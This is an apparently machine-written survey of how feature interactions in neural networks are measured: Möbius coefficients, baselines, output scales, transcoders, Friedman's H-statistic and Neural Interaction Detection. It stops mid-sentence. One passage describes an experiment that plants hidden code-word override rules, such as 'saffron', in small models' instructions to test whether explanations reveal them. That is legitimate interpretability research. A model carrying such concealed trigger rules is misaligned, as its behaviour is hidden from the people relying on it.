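# Feature interactions in neural networks: how they are explained, and why summaries of them mislead

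## What a feature interaction is, and the choices that fix its size

A feature interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two or more features on a model's output and the sum of their separate effects. A feature is whatever unit someone wants to explain, such as a word in a sentence, a pixel, a column in a table, or a pattern that a neural network represents internally. For example, in a model that scores film reviews as positive or negative, "good" might raise the score and "not" might do little on its own, but "not good" would lower the score, so adding the two separate effects would give the wrong sign.

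The idea is much older than neural networks. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the factorial experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in the 1840s. A factorial experiment tries every combination of the treatments instead of varying one at a time. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that no other design gives information about interactions. Neural networks learn useful combinations of features without anyone listing them in advance, which accounts for much of their accuracy and much of the difficulty in explaining them. The most popular explanation methods nevertheless give one score per feature.

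Such per-word scores cannot distinguish a rule that fires on either of two words from a rule that needs both, since each rule treats its two words alike. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured the effect of this limitation by putting override rules about code words, such as "saffron", into the instructions of small language models that return probabilities instead of text. Four other models then had to predict one such model's decisions from the input and a short explanation, without seeing the rule. With per-word scores alone, they got at most one in ten right on inputs that held only part of what an AND rule required. Adding the signs of the pairwise interactions raised accuracy over all 55 test inputs from 0.800 to 0.982 for one predictor and from 0.800 to 0.964 for another. The third gained two percentage points and the fourth lost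 two.

### The definition for two features

Putting a number on an interaction requires a decision about what the model should receive when a feature is missing. A value function, v(S), records that decision: it gives the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values. The others take stand-in values, called the baseline. For two features the interaction is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

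Suppose the review model outputs 0 when neither word is present, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good". The interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. Grouping the terms differently shows that adding "not" changes the effect of "good" from +2 to −1, a change of −3.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) calls this quantity a discrete derivative and defines it in the presence of a particular set of other features. "Not" and "good" may interact differently inside a full review than they do alone. The formula is model-agnostic, meaning it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and it requires four runs of the model.

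For continuous inputs, the counterpart of the four-term difference is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how fast the slope along x₁ changes with x₂. For smooth functions, integrating this derivative over the rectangle between the baseline and the input gives exactly the four-term difference.

However, as Tsang and colleagues point out, the derivative version does not apply to networks built from piecewise-linear units. The most common of these is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so the four-term interaction is 1. But f is linear on each side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the mixed derivative is zero on both sides, and the interaction comes entirely from the change in slope at the line.

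### Larger sets

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so a pair has order two. The Möbius coefficient, also called the Harsanyi dividend, extends the four-term difference to any order. It is the effect of a set that remains after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The formula also runs backwards: adding up a(T) over every subset T of S returns v(S). *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out the case of two features. If the outputs are α for neither, β for the first, γ for the second and δ for both, the four coefficients are α, β − α, γ − α and δ − β − γ + α. The last is the pair interaction again.

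Three logical rules show how to read the result. In each, an absent feature counts as 0 and a present one as 1.

| Rule | v(neither) | v(first) | v(second) | v(both) | a(first) | a(second) | a(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR (exactly one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

AND is a pure interaction because neither feature has an effect alone. The coefficient for OR is negative because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. For XOR it is −2 because each feature's effect reverses from +1 to −1 when the other is present. A positive sign therefore indicates features that work only together, while a negative sign indicates features that either repeat or cancel each other, so the sign alone does not distinguish OR from XOR.

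A short rule can also require many coefficients. An OR of ten words has 1,023, because every non-empty set of those words has a coefficient of +1 or −1. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) avoids this by splitting the output into two parts and describing one with OR terms, each active when at least one of its members is present.

Checking only pairs can also miss an interaction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives the example of an XOR of three inputs, with a value function that averages over random values for any missing inputs. If any one input is hidden, the average output is the same constant, whatever the other two are. Every pairwise coefficient is therefore exactly zero, and the whole signal is in the three-way interaction, which has size ½.

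Going further is difficult because the number of feature sets grows so quickly. Each feature is either in a set or out of it, so n features have 2ⁿ possible sets, including the empty one. Twenty features have 190 pairs but 1,048,576 sets; a hundred have 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for running a model on every subset at about 20 features, fewer than the words in many sentences. For longer inputs, researchers have to limit the order of the interactions or assume that most coefficients are close to zero. If only K coefficients are non-zero, the algorithm in *Learning to Understand* (2024) recovers them, under certain assumptions, from a number of model runs that grows in proportion to K times n.

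All these coefficients describe the model at one input, so they are local explanations. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over its whole range or over a dataset. A local and a global explanation can disagree and both be correct. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a global interaction because it cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. But at the input (0.3, 0.3), with baseline (0, 0), its local interaction is zero, because the output is zero everywhere between the baseline and the input. Averaging local values does not reliably reveal global interactions. In the three-way XOR, the coefficient is +½ on half of the possible inputs and −½ on the other half, so its plain average is zero. Averages also depend on which inputs the dataset contains.

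### How the baseline changes the number

For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1), the size of the interaction depends on the baseline, even though the model and input stay the same. With baseline (0,0), the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 1. With baseline (0.5, 0.5), they are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the interaction is 0.25. With baseline (1,0), the interaction is 0 because replacing x₁ by its baseline changes nothing. The mixed derivative of this function is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is the area of the rectangle between baseline and input, (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which changes with the baseline.

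The individual effects also change with the baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3,4). With baseline (2,3), there is a single effect, a pair interaction of w. With baseline (1,1), the same output splits into four effects that still sum to w: 2w for the empty set, −4w for the first feature, −3w for the second and 6w for the pair. A summary of the second result would describe two features that each work against the output and strongly reinforce each other, although the model contains only one product.

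Ren and colleagues think the correct baseline is the one that removes the effects involving the missing feature and creates no new ones, which yields the simplest explanation. They scored common baselines for images by the ratio of left-over and newly created effects to the original ones, so lower is better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with zero scored 1.17 and replacing them with the average pixel value scored 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, zero did better than the average, at 0.66 against 0.80. Baselines learned by their own method scored best on both sets, at 0.22 and 0.12, which is expected because the method chooses values that simplify the explanation.

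Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view. Also using x₁x₂, they argue that different baselines correspond to different comparison questions, and that each result is valid for its own question. Their position seems safer for real networks. The simplicity criterion gives a clear answer when the function is known to be one product, but we have no such formula for a trained network to check the simplest account against. An interaction value is therefore incomplete unless its baseline is reported with it.

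A baseline can also create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. If two columns of a table always match in the data, keeping one and replacing the other creates a row that never occurs, and the measured interaction then depends on the model's output for that row. One remedy is to fill in missing features with values that are likely given the ones that remain. Sarpong and Commey note that this conditional value function agrees with plain replacement only when the features are independent. For text, Delaunay deletes absent words by default rather than replacing them with a mask symbol, because many language models never saw that symbol in training.

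### How the output scale changes the number

A classifier's output has at least two natural scales: the probability p and the logit, or log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is unbounded. Networks typically add up evidence in logits and convert the total to a probability at the end. Suppose two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. In logits, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. In probability, the output is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction is about −0.28. It is negative because one feature alone brings the probability close to 1, and the second can then raise it only a little.

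The starting point matters too:

| Starting logit | p with neither | p with one | p with both | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 |

Whether two features look redundant, independent or mutually reinforcing depends on how likely the outcome was without them. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) points out that logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, has interactions in probability even with no interaction term in its formula.

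Statisticians know this problem well. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the output scale makes the effects add up. They illustrate it with figures from a 2002 lung cancer study by Gustavsson and colleagues. Compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, the relative risk was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos exposure alone and 43.1 for both. The joint figure would be 30.9 if the effects added and 221.3 if they multiplied. The interaction is positive on the plain scale, at 12.2, though not statistically significant. On a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition, it is clearly negative.

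They write that biology rarely determines which scale is right, so the choice has to depend on the study's purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The answer depends on the number of additional cases, so the plain scale is the relevant one.

Some interactions remain under any order-preserving change of scale. If a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, as in XOR, no such change makes the effects additive. Berrington de González and Cox warn against calling only these reversals real, because many interactions of practical importance can be removed by a change of scale.

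For language models, the choice of scale determines which interactions stand out from the rest. Delaunay used the same 32 runs on five candidate words to compute pair interactions in both probability and log-odds, then counted how often the largest ones identified both the planted words and the type of rule. For OR rules with two code words, log-odds succeeded in 97.5% of cases, compared with 87.7% for probability. For AND rules, probability succeeded in every case, compared with 91.1% for log-odds.

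Both results arise where the probability is close to 0 or 1. With two redundant cues, the probability is already near 1, and removing one cue may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Under an AND rule, the probability is near 0 until both words are present, and the logarithm magnifies trivial differences between such small probabilities. The pattern may not be general, because log-odds had no advantage on OR rules when an ordinary language model answered the same questions with a single token. The interaction's sign was more reliable than its size. Once the two code words were known, the four-run formula gave the right sign in 98 to 100% of cases on either scale.

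### Matching outputs and matching steps

An explanation built from interactions is often a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the model. Two standards apply to it. Output faithfulness is how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Mechanism faithfulness is whether the explanation shows the same intermediate steps that the model performs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls them behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. It defines explanatory faithfulness as a close match, at each layer, between the internal values that the explanation implies and the model's own, over a given distribution of data.

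Two tiny networks show why the first standard does not guarantee the second:

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A and B both compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1, so they have the same Möbius coefficients (1, 1 and −2). But they compute it differently, because B has a unit that fires only when both inputs are present and A has no such unit. Their outputs can also differ outside the original four inputs. For example, at (0.5, 0.5), A gives 0 and B gives 1.

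Ren and colleagues arrange a network's Möbius coefficients into what they call a causal graph, and they prove that it reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. This exact match follows from the inversion formula and would hold equally for a table of random numbers. Their substantive result is the experimental finding that fewer than 100 large coefficients are usually enough for a close match. This makes the explanation short, but it does not show that the network computes those terms, just as the coefficient of −2 does not show whether A or B produced it.

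Output faithfulness is also not a single quantity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines measures that rank the same two explanations of one output in opposite order, so the choice of measure partly decides which explanation scores better. Delaunay's data include a mild example from a common test, which removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the output falls. The test can measure that fall in probability or in log-odds. On all six models that return probabilities instead of text, word scores computed on the same scale as the test did slightly better than those computed on the other scale, though the differences were too small to be statistically significant. On the seventh model, an ordinary language model that answered with a single token, the scores computed in probability did better on both measures.

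### The parts of a network

Checking mechanism faithfulness requires knowing which steps a network takes. A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Interactions require the nonlinear function, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums. A purely linear network therefore has no interactions, however deep it is. A single ReLU is enough to create an interaction, as in the earlier example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The simplest multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block with two sets of weights and a nonlinear function between them.

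Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of activations for each. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and every token it can draw information from has a matching list called a key. The model scores each query against each key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. Because the model computes each score by multiplying something about one token by something about another, attention produces interactions by design.

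The residual stream is the running total that connects these parts. At each token, every attention or MLP layer takes the current total as input and adds its result to it. Addition creates no interactions, so they can arise only in the nonlinear functions inside MLPs, the attention patterns, and the normalization steps that rescale the total. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore simplifies its analysis by holding attention patterns and normalization fixed for a given prompt. As a result, it does not explain why the model attended where it did.

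An internal feature is usually a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The feature is more active when the activations extend further along that direction.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart. Activating one at strength 1 then produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the other two. A network can function despite this interference if few features are active at once, but the interference makes interactions harder to study, because an apparent effect of one feature on another may just be overlap between their directions.

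A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is designed to undo the overlap. Researchers train it to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. The training objective penalizes both the reconstruction error and the amount of activity in the SAE. The directions it finds often correspond to recognizable concepts. An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the network, but not how the next layer uses them.

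A transcoder is designed for that next step. It has a similar sparse design, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can substitute it for the layer and trace which features affect which others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that, in tests on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

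Mechanism faithfulness matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE models what a network represents, whereas a transcoder models what it computes, and the same outputs can be computed in more than one way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, tests transcoders on a model whose mechanism is known. The model takes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on varied data learned exactly this solution. When one data point, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a unit that detects that point and outputs it whole.

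Anyone reading the transcoder would report a third-order interaction in a function whose inputs don't interact. The sparsity penalty is part of the cause, because it is lower when one unit represents the repeated point than when three do. In this toy case, Olah nearly eliminated the false unit by also training the transcoder to match the model's slopes, meaning how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to the note, a perfect match may be the wrong target for real networks because superposition probably blurs those slopes.

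## One number for a whole model: Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic is a global measure of how strongly two features interact, expressed as a single number for a whole dataset. Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced it in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It is model-agnostic, so it works on neural networks.

### Partial dependence and the H-statistic

The score is computed from partial dependence, which is a model's average output when one feature is set to a chosen value. Suppose a model predicts house prices from size, location and age. To find the partial dependence at a size of 100 square metres, an analyst sets the size in every row of the dataset to 100, leaves the other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other sizes gives a curve. Setting both size and location gives a surface, with one average for each combination of the two.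 In the terms of the previous section, partial dependence is a value function whose stand-in values come from the rows of the dataset.

Write PD₁ and PD₂ for the curves of two features and PD₁₂ for their surface, each shifted to have mean zero over the data. If the features do not interact, the surface is the sum of the curves. The H-statistic measures how far this fails:

H² = Σ (PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂)² / Σ PD₁₂², with both sums over the rows of the dataset.

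The numerator is the variation in the surface that the two curves don't account for, and the denominator is the surface's total variation. H² is 0 when the curves add up to the surface and 1 when both curves are flat, which means the features matter only in combination.

Researchers report both H² and its square root, H, which are easy to confuse. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) lists six values of H for a neural network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. The largest is 0.18, so the largest H² is only about 0.03. The paper concludes that interactions account for less than 5% of the variance in the prediction. Strictly, H² divides by the variance of each feature pair's own surface, so each percentage refers to a different total.

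A second version asks whether one feature interacts with anything else:

H₁² = Σ (f − PD₁ − PD₋₁)² / Σ f²,

where f is the model's output, also shifted to mean zero, and PD₋₁ is the partial dependence on every feature except the first. This version can detect interactions that pairs miss. For the three-way XOR from the previous section, the pairwise score is zero divided by zero, but H₁² is 1, and so is the score for each of the other two inputs.

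Friedman and Popescu recommend starting with the one-against-all score, then checking pairs, then triples. They tested this on 5,000 rows of artificial data with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect. The true function contained a three-way interaction among the first three features, an interaction between the fourth and fifth, and additive effects from three more features. They subtracted from each score the average value it takes by chance. Among the first ten features, the results pointed to exactly the interactions they had built in.

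### One function, different scores

The score depends on the data as well as the model. Take f = x₁x₂ again, now with independent inputs that both have mean m and variance 1. Averaging over x₂ replaces it with its mean, so the curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope m, and the same holds for x₂. The part of the surface that the curves miss is

x₁x₂ − m² − m(x₁ − m) − m(x₂ − m) = (x₁ − m)(x₂ − m),

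which has variance 1. The whole surface has variance (1 + m²)² − m⁴ = 1 + 2m², so H² = 1/(1 + 2m²).

| Mean of both inputs | Slope of each curve | Variance the curves miss | Variance of the surface | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 1/19 |

The function is the same in every row. Two analysts could correctly compute H for the same model on data from two different populations, and one could report a pure interaction while the other reports an almost additive model.

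The missed part, (x₁ − m)(x₂ − m), is the four-term interaction from the previous section with baseline (m, m), so the data now determine the baseline. They also affect the numerator, which in general is the product of the two input variances. Doubling the standard deviation of both features makes the numerator 16 times as large.

The same is true of logical rules. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise, and each word independently appears in a fraction p of the texts. Then H² = (1 − p)/(1 + p). For the same AND rule, H² is 0.82 if each word is in 10% of the texts, 0.33 at 50% and 0.05 at 90%.

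### Moving effects between single features and pairs

Part of the product x₁x₂ ended up in the curves for single features. The functional ANOVA addresses how much belongs there. It writes a function as a constant plus one term for each feature, each pair, and so on up to the full set of features. Without further rules, we can do this in many ways. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that we can move effects between single features and pairs without changing any prediction. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. The first formula has two single-feature effects and an interaction, while the second has only an interaction.

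The functional ANOVA fixes the split between individual effects and interactions by requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own features, weighted by how common the inputs are. This leaves as little variance as possible in the interactions. Lengerich and colleagues call what remains a pure interaction and extract it with an algorithm called purification. Given a table of interaction values, the algorithm moves each row's average into the effect of the row's feature, does the same for columns, and repeats until every average is zero.

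The AND rule shows the steps, assuming that the four input combinations are equally common. At first, the interaction table contains the whole rule, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) for the two values of x₁ and columns for the values of x₂. The row averages are 0 and 0.5, and moving them to the effect of x₁ leaves rows (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25, and moving them to the effect of x₂ leaves rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The effect of x₁ still averages 0.25, so that average is moved to the constant.

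| Rule | Constant | Effect of switching on either feature | Pure interaction, inputs equal | Pure interaction, inputs different | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 1/3 |
| OR | 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 1/3 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |

AND and OR have pure interactions of the same size but opposite sign. Because the H-statistic squares the interaction, it gives both rules the same score.

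Purification can change what an analyst concludes from a trained model. Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) to house prices in California. The raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. High prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco caused this error, and purification removed it. In models trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, purification reversed the sign of many single-feature effects. The strength of these effects also varied with the weighting of the inputs.

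It can also change how an experiment is interpreted. Wright and colleagues had earlier tested random forests, which average many decision trees, on five kinds of simulated genetic data, with discouraging results for the forests' ability to learn interactions. After purification, four of the five kinds had interactions of identical size, but their single-feature effects differed, and were three times as strong in the "synergistic" data as in the "interaction only" data. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests recover interactions more readily when the features involved also have strong effects of their own.

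They argue that the right weighting is the true distribution of the data, which analysts usually have to estimate. Purification also does not settle which output scale to use. For example, x₁x₂ has a pure interaction, but log(x₁x₂) has none because it equals log x₁ + log x₂.

When features are independent, the numerator of the H-statistic is exactly the pure pair interaction, summed over the data. The score's most serious problems come from its denominator and from dependence between features.

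### False interactions

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) demonstrate both problems in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. They generated 1,000 rows from a standard test function,

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise,

with ten independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only x₁ and x₂ interact, and x₆ to x₁₀ have no effect. They then trained a random forest and computed H for every pair. The true interaction stood out, but so did numerous strong interactions among the five irrelevant features.

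The cause is the denominator. A trained model usually responds slightly to irrelevant features, so their joint surface is almost flat. If most of its tiny variation is non-additive, H is close to 1. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) reports a worse result with boosted trees on the same test function. The two highest scores went to pairs of irrelevant features, (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), ahead of the only real interaction.

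A better-trained model does not necessarily solve this. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) proves that a surface containing only interaction has an H² of 1, however small the interaction is, so a false interaction can keep its score as it shrinks towards zero. Real interactions score lower when their features also have strong separate effects, as x₁x₂ does at m = 3. Each added irrelevant feature also creates more irrelevant pairs that could score high.

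Inglis and colleagues therefore drop the denominator and report the square root of the average squared gap, which is in the same units as the model's output. In their simulation, this removed most of the false interactions among irrelevant features. However, the result is no longer a share and cannot be compared across models with different output units. Friedman and Popescu had suggested dividing by the variance of the model's whole output as a compromise. They kept the original denominator for analysts who also want to find real interactions that have little influence.

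Dropping the denominator does not help with correlated features. In a second simulation, Inglis and colleagues replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, which gave it a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄. Both features still had purely additive effects in the true function, yet the unnormalised score showed a moderate interaction between them.

The cause here is that the partial dependence curves average over combinations of inputs that do not occur. When x₄ is 0.1, the new x₅ always lies between 0.07 and 0.37. But the curve for x₄ at 0.1 also uses the x₅ values from every other row, including some above 0.9. The training data contained no such combinations, so nothing in it made the forest's predictions there additive. The surface for the pair uses only combinations that occur, so the two curves do not add up to it.

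The same mismatch allows H to exceed 1, which is impossible with independent features. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula gives H² = (1 + ρ²)/(2(1 − ρ)²). H² is 0.5 for independent inputs, 2.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 90 at 0.9. At high correlations the two inputs are nearly equal in every real row, so the output hardly varies and the denominator is small. The separate curves still vary widely because they average over pairs of values that are far apart.

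Inglis and colleagues also found probable false interactions in real data. They trained a random forest to predict how many new students enrolled at each of 777 American colleges, and it explained 96% of the variance on held-out colleges. The three most prominent interactions were between pairs of three features: the numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates. These features are highly correlated, and the plotted surfaces for the pairs looked additive.

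Whether such an interaction is false depends on whether the question is about the model or the world. The forest may well be non-additive in regions without data, in which case the score describes the model correctly but not the world. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that evaluating a model outside its data can be right for someone who wants to know how it behaves there. Friedman and Popescu were interested in the world, and they reduced false interactions during training by encouraging each tree to split repeatedly on the same feature, a remedy that works only for trees.

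### Thresholds, significance and location

No agreed value of H separates a strong interaction from a weak one. A universal threshold would be hard to justify because the score for x₁x₂ changes so much with the mean of its inputs.

Deciding whether a score differs from zero is also difficult. To test this, Friedman and Popescu fit a purely additive model to the data, shuffle its errors, and add them back to its predictions, which creates artificial datasets without interactions. They then retrain the full model on each dataset, and the resulting scores show how large H can be by chance. The test works for any type of model that has an additive counterpart, but it requires retraining, so someone who has only a finished network can't use it. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, therefore describes the test as specific to certain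 models. *SAILS* (2026), a newer detection method, computes p-values for a fixed model but treats them as a rough guide, because the usual test assumes random noise and a fixed model's outputs have none.

According to *Feature Interaction*, a pairwise score on n rows needs up to 2n² model runs, and a one-against-all score needs up to 3n². With 1,000 rows, that is two million and three million runs. Analysts often use a random sample of rows to reduce the computation, but the scores then vary from sample to sample. Inglis and colleagues used 20 rows to compute the scores for one 17-feature model, which still took 79 seconds.

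Even a precise score gives only the average strength of an interaction, not its shape or the part of a feature's range where it acts (Britton, 2019, *VINE*). A high H could come from a moderate effect everywhere or a large one in a few rows. The usual advice is to plot the two-feature surface for any pair with a high score.

### Averaging changes instead of outputs

The conditional value function from the previous section would avoid unrealistic combinations by averaging only over rows where x₁ is close to the chosen value. But this creates a different false interaction. For f = x₁ + x₂ with standardized inputs and a correlation of 0.9, rows with a high x₁ also tend to have a high x₂, so the average output rises by 1.9 for each unit of x₁. The same is true for x₂, so the two curves add up to 1.9(x₁ + x₂), almost twice the true output. The difference looks like an interaction, although f has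 none.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both errors by averaging changes in the model's output. The method divides the range of x₁ into narrow intervals. For each row in an interval, it computes how much the output changes when x₁ moves from the lower end to the upper end and the row's other features stay the same. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds the averages along the range. For x₁ + x₂, this gives the correct slope of 1. The rows stay realistic because x₁ never moves far from its actual value.

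Inglis and colleagues suggest replacing partial dependence with ALE curves and surfaces in their unnormalised score. This would address the correlation problem, but the score would still be one average over the dataset.

### Splitting the data into regions

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses the averaging itself. In one example, a model predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days. Separate partial dependence curves for the two kinds of day show this difference, which a single curve hides.

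Their method, GADGET, finds such splits automatically. It starts from the effect curve of each row. If a feature has no interactions, these curves all have the same shape, so differences in shape are a sign of interaction. The algorithm looks for the split of the data that reduces these differences most, then splits the resulting regions in the same way. The method works with partial dependence, ALE and curves based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its features.

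How well this works depends on the interaction. Suppose the output is x₁ when x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise, and x₂ is positive half the time. If the features are independent and x₁ has mean zero, H² is 1 and both partial dependence curves are flat. One split at x₂ = 0 gives two regions with slopes of +1 and −1 in x₁ and no interaction within either region. The product x₁x₂ is harder because its slope in x₁ changes continuously with x₂. If x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a split at zero reduces the squared interaction within each region to a quarter, and no finite number of splits removes it.

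Britton's *VINE* had earlier formed regions by grouping rows with similar curves and then looking for a rule to describe each group. Herbinger and colleagues prefer to choose the rule directly, because groups formed without one can lead to misleading interpretations. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that such methods may still split on a feature that is merely correlated with the one that interacts. The regions could then be useful even though their descriptions name the wrong feature.

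### Interaction maps of a fixed network

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the functional ANOVA to produce a map for each pair of features in a trained neural network. It divides each feature's range into a few bins and fits a surrogate to the network's outputs, with one table of effects per feature and one per pair. It then centres the tables so that each row and column of a pair's table sums to zero. The sign of each cell in a pair's table shows the direction of the interaction in that part of the two features' ranges.

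Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods based on Shapley values, using small networks trained on one artificial and two real datasets. ORACLE's rankings of the pairs matched the reference answers most closely on all three. However, the comparison favours ORACLE because the reference answers were functional ANOVA interactions, which ORACLE estimates. The formulas for those answers also average over rows with similar values, the approach that finds an interaction in x₁ + x₂ when the inputs are correlated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong dependence between features can make their reference answers misleading.

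The maps showed which pairs interact more accurately than where they interact. On aircraft wing noise data, which has five features and only ten pairs, ORACLE scored 0.91 out of 1 for ranking the pairs. But when the researchers compared the strongest tenth of each map with the strongest tenth of the correct one, the overlap was only 0.20 out of 1. A simpler version that averaged each pair separately did better on both measures, scoring 0.99 and 0.23.

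The ranking score also varied with the number of bins per feature. In a separate comparison on the same data, it was 0.91 with three bins, 0.98 with five and 0.85 with nine. Finer grids leave too few rows in each cell, and the overlap fell from 0.30 with three bins to 0.09 with nine. The method covers only pairs of features, and it was less competitive on networks whose inputs were compressed representations of images or text, where single features have no clear meaning.

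## Reading interactions from a network's weights: Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) estimates which features interact in a trained network by reading its weights. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) introduced it in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, mainly for multilayer perceptrons with ReLU units. Unlike the H-statistic, NID scores a pair of features without running the model.

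### Why interacting features must share a hidden unit

NID uses a global definition of interaction. A set of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one feature in the set. Under this definition, if three features interact, so does each pair of them. The three-way XOR therefore has three interacting pairs, although its pairwise coefficients were zero in the earlier example.

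A network's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, we can split that layer into units that do not depend on x₁ and units that do not depend on x₂. The output is the sum of the two groups' contributions, so x₁ and x₂ do not interact. The same argument works for larger sets of features, so features can interact only if paths from all of them lead to a common hidden unit.

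However, features that share a unit do not necessarily interact. In most trained networks nearly every weight is non-zero, so every feature reaches every unit and the rule excludes no combination of features. NID therefore also needs to measure how strong each interaction is.

### The score

For each unit in the first hidden layer, NID takes the smallest absolute weight from any feature in the set and multiplies it by a bound on the unit's influence on the output. The score is the sum of these products:

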